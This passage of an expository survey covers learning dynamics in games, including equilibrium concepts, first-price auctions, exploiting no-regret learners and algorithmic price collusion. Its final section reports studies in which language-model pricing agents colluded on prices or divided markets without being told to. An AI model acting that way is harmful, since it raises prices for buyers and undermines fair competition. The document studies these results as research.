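$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle v_i(x^t),w-x_i^t\rangle+\frac{L\lambda^2B^2}{2}.$$

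The sum is an ordinary regret for linear payoffs, so gradient ascent keeps it to order $\sqrt T$ even if the real payoffs are not concave. The remaining gain is of order $\lambda^2$, whereas a deviation of this size could in general gain order $\lambda$. In 2024, Yang Cai and colleagues used such local deviations to define $\Phi$-equilibria that players can learn efficiently in non-concave games. They showed that efficient learning is also possible when $\Phi$ is a finite list of deviations.

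### A loop of first-order equilibria

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, ask whether a learning rule can make the whole set of first-order equilibria stable. In their main example, two players choose points $x$ and $y$ in the cube $[0,1]^3$. The first earns

$$u_1(x,y)=\phi(x)+\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2,\qquad \phi(z)=z_1z_2-z_1z_3+z_2z_3-z_2,$$

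and the second earns $-u_1$. The second player again wants to match the first, so $y=x$ in every first-order equilibrium. The distance term then has no slope for the first player, whose gradient is

$$\nabla\phi(x)=(x_2-x_3,\;x_1+x_3-1,\;x_2-x_1).$$

This is zero at the centre of the cube. The first-order conditions also hold along six edges, which form a closed loop through

$$(0,0,0),\ (1,0,0),\ (1,1,0),\ (1,1,1),\ (0,1,1),\ (0,0,1)$$

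and back to the start. On the first edge, for instance, $x=(t,0,0)$ and the gradient is $(0,t-1,-t)$. The first coordinate has no slope, and the other two are already at 0 and would gain nothing from increasing. These points are not Nash equilibria. If both players are at $(0,0,0)$, the first can gain 1.5 by jumping to $(1,1,1)$.

Soleymani and colleagues study deterministic, continuous learning rules that stay put at every first-order equilibrium. They prove that no such rule can both lead to this set from every starting point and keep play near the set whenever it starts close enough. The reason is the same as in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, whose Nash equilibria also form a loop. The result also covers optimistic and momentum methods that store a limited amount of extra information, as long as this information does not change the shape of the target. It holds for approximate first-order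 equilibria with small enough errors, and in all quadratic zero-sum games with nearly the same payoffs.

A simpler argument gives the same conclusion for this game. If play that started near the centre or the loop stayed near it, and every starting point led to one or the other, then the starting points leading to each would form two separate open regions that together filled the space, which is impossible because the space is connected. The same argument applies to Chicken, with its three isolated Nash equilibria. The loop adds to this result only if we drop the centre from the target, since even a rule aimed at the loop alone would fail.

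Players can still find a first-order equilibrium in some cases despite the theorem. A single player who climbs $\phi$ by continuous gradient ascent goes to the centre if it starts on the diagonal between $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, and to the loop if it starts anywhere else. Every start leads to a first-order solution, but the centre is unstable. The theorem also does not cover rules that pick one equilibrium, move along the set of equilibria or randomise, so it does not apply to a player who keeps using random experiments to estimate gradients. Soleymani and colleagues also cite a 2026 result that finding an approximate first-order equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for quadratic zero-sum games on a cube.

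### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders know their own values for the item but not each other's, so a strategy specifies a bid for every possible value. If two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. First-price auctions don't satisfy monotonicity or a weaker condition that convergence proofs often use instead, but gradient-based learners usually end up near equilibrium in simulations.

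Low external regret only partly explains this. It leads to a Bayesian CCE, in which no bidder gains by committing to one fixed bid for a given value. If the cumulative distribution of values is strictly concave, meaning that lower values are more common than higher ones, the CCEs of finely discretised auctions must be close to the equilibrium. If higher values are more common, some CCEs can remain far from the equilibrium no matter how fine the grid is.

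*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient learners satisfy a stricter condition, called semicoarse correlated equilibrium. Away from the edges of the strategy space, a gradient learner moves in proportion to its payoffs. Any smooth function $h$ of its mixed strategy therefore rises whenever the player would gain by shifting its strategy in the direction $\nabla h$. Since $h$ is bounded, it cannot keep rising, so the average gain from that deviation must disappear.

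Semicoarse equilibria use quadratic functions $h$, whose gradients have the form $Qx+q$ with a symmetric matrix $Q$. Deviations of this form include committing to one action and exchanging two actions, which means playing $b$ in place of $a$ and $a$ in place of $b$. The exchange corresponds to $h=-\frac12(x_a-x_b)^2$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ but not $b$ with $a$ is generally not a gradient, so the concept is weaker than CE.

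Two earlier examples show the difference. In the matching game where C is a slightly worse version of A, playing (C, C) half the time and (B, B) half the time is a CCE. It fails the semicoarse test because exchanging A and C gains a player 0.1 whenever they hear C, and players never hear A. In rock-paper-scissors, the distribution where a referee names the same sign to both players is not a CE, but it passes the semicoarse test. A player who exchanges Rock and Paper wins after hearing "Rock" but loses just as often after hearing "Paper", and all other symmetric exchanges cancel in the same way.

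For auctions with finitely many values and bids, Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that every limit point of the time-averaged play of projected gradient ascent is a semicoarse equilibrium. The result requires suitably decreasing step sizes and exact expected gradients for every value a bidder might have. To see how far such equilibria can be from the usual one, the researchers solve linear programs for auctions with two bidders whose values and bids lie on the grid $0,1/\xi,\dots,1$.

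In one case, the density of values was $2v$, so high values were more common and each bidder's equilibrium bid was two thirds of its value. The largest average squared distance from the equilibrium bids fell roughly like $1/(10\xi)$. At $\xi=20$ this is about 0.005, which means bids typically differed from the equilibrium bids by about 0.07. Because the equilibrium has one bid for each value, a small average squared distance means that bids are close to equilibrium in most rounds. Large cycles would increase this distance, whereas they can cancel out when we average each player's strategy in Chicken.

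The shrinkage was found numerically and has not been proved for cases that the CCE results do not already cover. The linear program took about 20 seconds at $\xi=20$ and 11 minutes at $\xi=30$. This increase and numerical problems discouraged the researchers from trying finer grids. The semicoarse set shrinks slowly if values are concentrated near the top, and individual results depend on how well the grid lines up with the equilibrium bids. Other choices of $h$ may rule out more. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) uses cubic functions to eliminate strategies step by step.

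Real bidders do not see exact expected gradients. They have one value at a time, and a losing bidder earns zero and may not learn how much more it needed to bid. Bürgermeister and colleagues expect noisy gradient learners to follow the same average path when their steps are small, but they leave open the proof for sampled auction outcomes. A convergence rate for bidders who see only their own payoffs would also have to account for how rarely a bidder with a low value wins.

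## Do the outcomes serve the players, and would they keep to the learning rule?

Players can reach an equilibrium and still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If a player cooperates with probability $x^t$ in round $t$, always defecting would have earned $\sum_t x^t$ more. A no-regret learner keeps this sum to order $\sqrt T$, so it cooperates in a vanishing share of rounds.

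Exp3's regret bound implies that a player cooperates on average in fewer than 6,700 of the first million rounds. Two such learners earn about 1 each per round, instead of the 3 they would earn by both cooperating. A no-regret learner does no better against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's last move. Always cooperating would earn the learner 3 per round, but regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so the learner still learns to defect and earns about 1.

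Correlated equilibria can also be worse than every Nash equilibrium. Suppose the referee in Chicken tells both drivers to dare with probability 1/5 and picks each pure equilibrium with probability 2/5. A driver who hears "Dare" faces an opponent who dares one time in three, and is therefore indifferent between daring and yielding, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The drivers' payoffs total 7.2, compared with at least 9 in every Nash equilibrium and 12 if both yield.

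### How bad can a CCE be?

In some games, Roughgarden's smoothness argument limits the damage. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) states it for games in which players minimise costs. Let $J_i(a)$ be player $i$'s cost, $C(a)$ the total cost and $a^*$ the profile with the lowest total. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda>0$ and $\mu<1$, if for all profiles $a$ and $a^*$

$$\sum_i J_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\le\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a).$$

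In a CCE, no player gains by committing to its part of $a^*$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[C(a)]\le\sum_i\mathbb{E}[J_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})]\le\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}[C(a)],$$

and the expected total cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the minimum.

Take drivers who choose routes through a network where the delay on each road equals the number of cars on it. A road with $z$ cars contributes $z^2$ to the total delay. If $y$ drivers use that road in the best profile, each of them would meet at most $z+1$ cars there after switching alone. For whole numbers,

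$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2 .$$

Adding this up over the roads gives $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$, so the total delay in any CCE is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

A similar game with three drivers and six roads reaches this limit. Driver $i$ can use roads $A_i$ and $B_i$, or the other two drivers' $A$ roads and the next driver's $B$ road. If all choose the two-road option, each has a delay of 2. If all choose the three-road option, each $A$ road carries two cars and each $B$ road carries one, so each driver has a delay of 5. This is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone to the two-road option would be one of three cars on $A_i$ and one of two on $B_i$, and would still have a delay of 5.

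Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that the bound weakens only slightly for approximate CCEs. If each of $n$ drivers has average regret of at most $e$, the average total delay is at most $1.5ne$ more than 2.5 times the minimum. Bandit learners therefore get this guarantee even if their routes never settle.

The argument cannot give a bound better than the worst equilibrium. If mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 0.01 instead of 1, defecting is still dominant, and the learners get 1/300 of what they would get by cooperating. This fraction approaches zero as the payoff for mutual defection does.

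### Exploiting a learner

A player who knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner may do better by abandoning its own learning rule. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give an example close to this one, where the learner chooses the column:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

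The row player's Stackelberg value is the most it could earn by announcing a mixed strategy and having the learner best respond, with ties broken in the row player's favour. Here it is 0. If the row player chooses Bottom more than half the time, the learner answers with Mid. Otherwise, none of the learner's answers gives the row player more than 0 on average.

Now suppose the learner nearly always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues call such rules mean-based, and examples include multiplicative weights and common variants of Exp3. The row player chooses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, Left would have earned the learner 10, Mid −500 and Right 0. Left's total drops below Right's after about ten more rounds, and Mid's reaches Right's only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 490 rounds,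 and the row player earns 2 in each of them, an average of 0.98 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

The learner earns about 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned 1 more in each of those 490 rounds by playing Mid instead of Right, so its swap regret is large.

Low swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. Let $\alpha_b$ be the row player's average strategy in the rounds where the learner played action $b$. If the learner has low swap regret and used $b$ often, $b$ must be nearly a best response to $\alpha_b$. The row player's average payoff in those rounds is then about what it could have earned by announcing $\alpha_b$, which cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. This holds for every $b$, so it holds on average. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any rule without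 low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent can earn a fixed amount per round above its Stackelberg value.

A learner with low swap regret can still do badly. If its opponent always dares in Chicken, the learner learns to yield and gets 2, while the opponent gets 7. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated actions. The opponent adjusts its announced strategy slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response. Every other reply then earns the learner less by a fixed amount, so the learner rarely uses those replies, just as it rarely cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. But *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that an opponent facing two learners may earn less than its Stackelberg value.

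Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) prove that in game trees and other polytope games, a learner is safe from this kind of manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret is low. If that regret is zero, one can split the record of play into pairs of strategies in which the learner best responds, so the opponent earns at most its Stackelberg value in each. If the record cannot be split this way, the opponent earns more than its Stackelberg value under some choice of its payoff function.

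The efficient algorithm limits the opponent's extra gain to order $\sqrt{d_1d_2/T}$ per round, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the dimensions of the players' strategy sets. But the learner has to know its own payoff function and see the opponent's mixed strategy after every round. A learner who sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned has to meet a stricter condition. A bandit learner sees even less, since it observes only the payoff of the strategy it played.

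### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

People who delegate play to a learning agent can influence the other agents by giving their own agent false goals. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* analyzes this for two firms that choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, sell at a price of $1-q_1-q_2$, and have production costs of 1/2 per unit. When both firms give their agents their true goals, average play approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36.

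If firm 1 tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces 1/4 and the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8. Firm 1's true profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive, and when both firms choose their reports strategically, both report 2/5. Each then produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50. Misreporting puts the firms in a prisoner's dilemma, although buyers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. The calculation depends only on where average play ends up, so it also applies to bandit agents with low regret.

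Misreporting does not always hurt the users. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the actions to match and the other does not, each user can gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport optimally they earn the same as with truthful reports. In some games where one player has a dominant strategy, misreporting can even make both better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single user gains nothing by misreporting, because the other user's truthful agent learns to defect anyway. According to a companion paper, users gain by misreporting their values in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

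### Sellers that learned to charge high prices

The best-known experiment on learning sellers used Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simulated sellers repeatedly choose one of 15 prices. Each sees both prices from the previous period, which form the state $s$, and keeps an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run profit from charging $p$ in that state. After earning a profit $\pi$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates

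$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Big(\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Big).$$

The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ it chooses at random. It gets bandit feedback on profits, since it updates only the estimate for the price it charged. But it also sees its rival's price and can respond to it in the next period, so the argument about defection in the prisoner's dilemma does not apply.

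Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Average profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one seller was forced to undercut for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the other's price cut as a learned punishment that made undercutting unprofitable. Sellers who cared little about the future, or remembered no past prices, earned much less.

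At the midpoint of the parameter grid, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to converge, which is 97 years for a shop that reprices every hour. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that free exploration on this scale would cost a real firm substantial profit. But the slowness is partly due to Q-learning. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same stylised market, though only in some runs.

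### Punishment or missing information?

The high prices may result less from punishment than from sellers failing to learn what other prices would earn. Suppose a seller tries a low price while its rival is still experimenting with low prices, and earns little. Its profit estimate for that price stays low until it tries the price again, even if undercutting the rival has since become easy. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by John Asker and colleagues in which this kind of updating leads to high prices. Prices become competitive if short-sighted sellers instead get full-information feedback and update their estimate for every price using the profit it would have earned. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once experimentation ends, and gives a lower bound on the probability that high prices emerge.

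*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) is the most detailed test of the punishment story. It trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, then froze their strategies. Prices averaged 67% of the way from competitive to monopoly levels, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier pattern after one seller was forced to undercut the other. But in 94% of pairs, the rival also cut its price when a seller was forced to raise its own. In 89% of pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible state, so the return after an undercut is not evidence of a rule that detects cheating.

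A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues' interpretation would suggest. However, a seller could raise its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by playing the best response to its frozen partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way towards the monopoly level. The sellers had adapted to the partners they trained with and not learned a strategy that worked against others.

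These results are strong evidence against deterrence in this market, but they don't show how quickly a real competitor would find the profitable deviation. Computing that deviation requires full knowledge of the partner's strategy, and a live partner could adapt. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their own sellers and let them keep learning, profits also fell sharply but later partly recovered. In the main audit, every pair trained for a fixed two million periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the strategies had gone 100,000 periods without changing. In five pairs trained to that rule, the gain from the best deviation was smaller, at 10.4%.

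The sellers also behave differently from the no-regret learners in earlier sections. If both sellers keep their prices fixed at a level where one could raise its profit that period by undercutting slightly, that seller's external regret grows in proportion to time. An algorithm such as Exp3 would keep testing the lower price and eventually abandon the high one.

### High prices without threats

Prices can be above the competitive level even when one seller has low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina et al., 2024) shows that a seller facing any no-regret learner can raise prices by drawing its own from a fixed distribution, without responding to the learner.

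Suppose a buyer will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, who have no costs. One seller draws its price $P$ so that

$$\Pr(P>p)=\frac{1}{e\,p}\qquad\text{for }\tfrac1e\le p<1,$$

where $e\approx2.718$, and charges exactly 1 with the remaining probability $1/e$. A learner who charges any $p$ in this range earns $p\cdot\frac{1}{ep}=1/e$ on average. A slight change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The learner then sells with probability about $1/e$ and earns about 0.37. The other seller makes the sale whenever it is cheaper, and earns

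$$\int_{1/e}^1 p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac1e .$$

The buyer therefore pays about $2/e\approx0.74$ on average, although the competitive price is close to zero. If the learner has low swap regret, the other seller cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value, and the fixed distribution already earns it nearly that much. Neither seller can then gain much by changing its algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study learners with full information, but the argument requires only low regret against a fixed distribution, which bandit learners can also achieve. When both sellers use mean-based no-regret rules in this market, average play converges to the competitive price. A seller who faces a learner thus has a reason to stop learning and play the fixed distribution instead.

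High prices can also come from a mistaken model of demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who see only their own prices and sales. Each fits a straight line to its data, charges the price that maximises estimated revenue, and adds a small random change to keep learning. In their simulated duopoly, seller 1's true demand is

$$d_1=2.5-p_1+0.4\,p_2+\text{noise}.$$

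If the two prices happen to move together, seller 1 sees demand fall by only 0.6 for each unit it adds to its price. It then fits $2.5-0.6p_1$ and charges $2.5/1.2\approx2.08$, the price that maximises joint revenue. If the prices vary independently, the seller estimates the correct slope of −1, and both sellers move towards the competitive price of about 1.56.

Three simulated runs of 10,000 periods, using a standard schedule of shrinking price experiments, ended with one near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. Wu and Zeevi prove that if the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive outcome, but the experiments permanently reduce their revenue. Sellers who also track their rivals' prices avoid this loss and earn strictly more than those who don't. Tracking is each seller's dominant choice, so sellers who can see their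 rivals' prices would not keep to pure bandit learning.

### Language models and real markets

Language models are already trained, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of market practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues, who say they were the first to test whether language-model sellers collude without being told to. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe what Fish's team found as price fixing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided the markets for several goods without communicating.

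Such results may not carry over to markets with more varied sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that existing studies usually pair identical or nearly identical agents. It finds that differences in patience undermine high prices because the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which focuses on Q-learning, concludes that asymmetric pricing technology can increase collusion. Language-model experiments also provide little evidence about learning from payoffs alone. Two copies of a model share the same training, which includes much text about pricing and competition, so they might settle on similar prices even if they learned nothing from their own profits.

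In real markets, researchers can observe prices but usually not the software that sets them. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Firms rarely disclose how such software works, as Calvano and colleagues note, and researchers cannot tell from prices alone whether the stations' programs learned from their own profits or followed fixed rules for responding to competitors.
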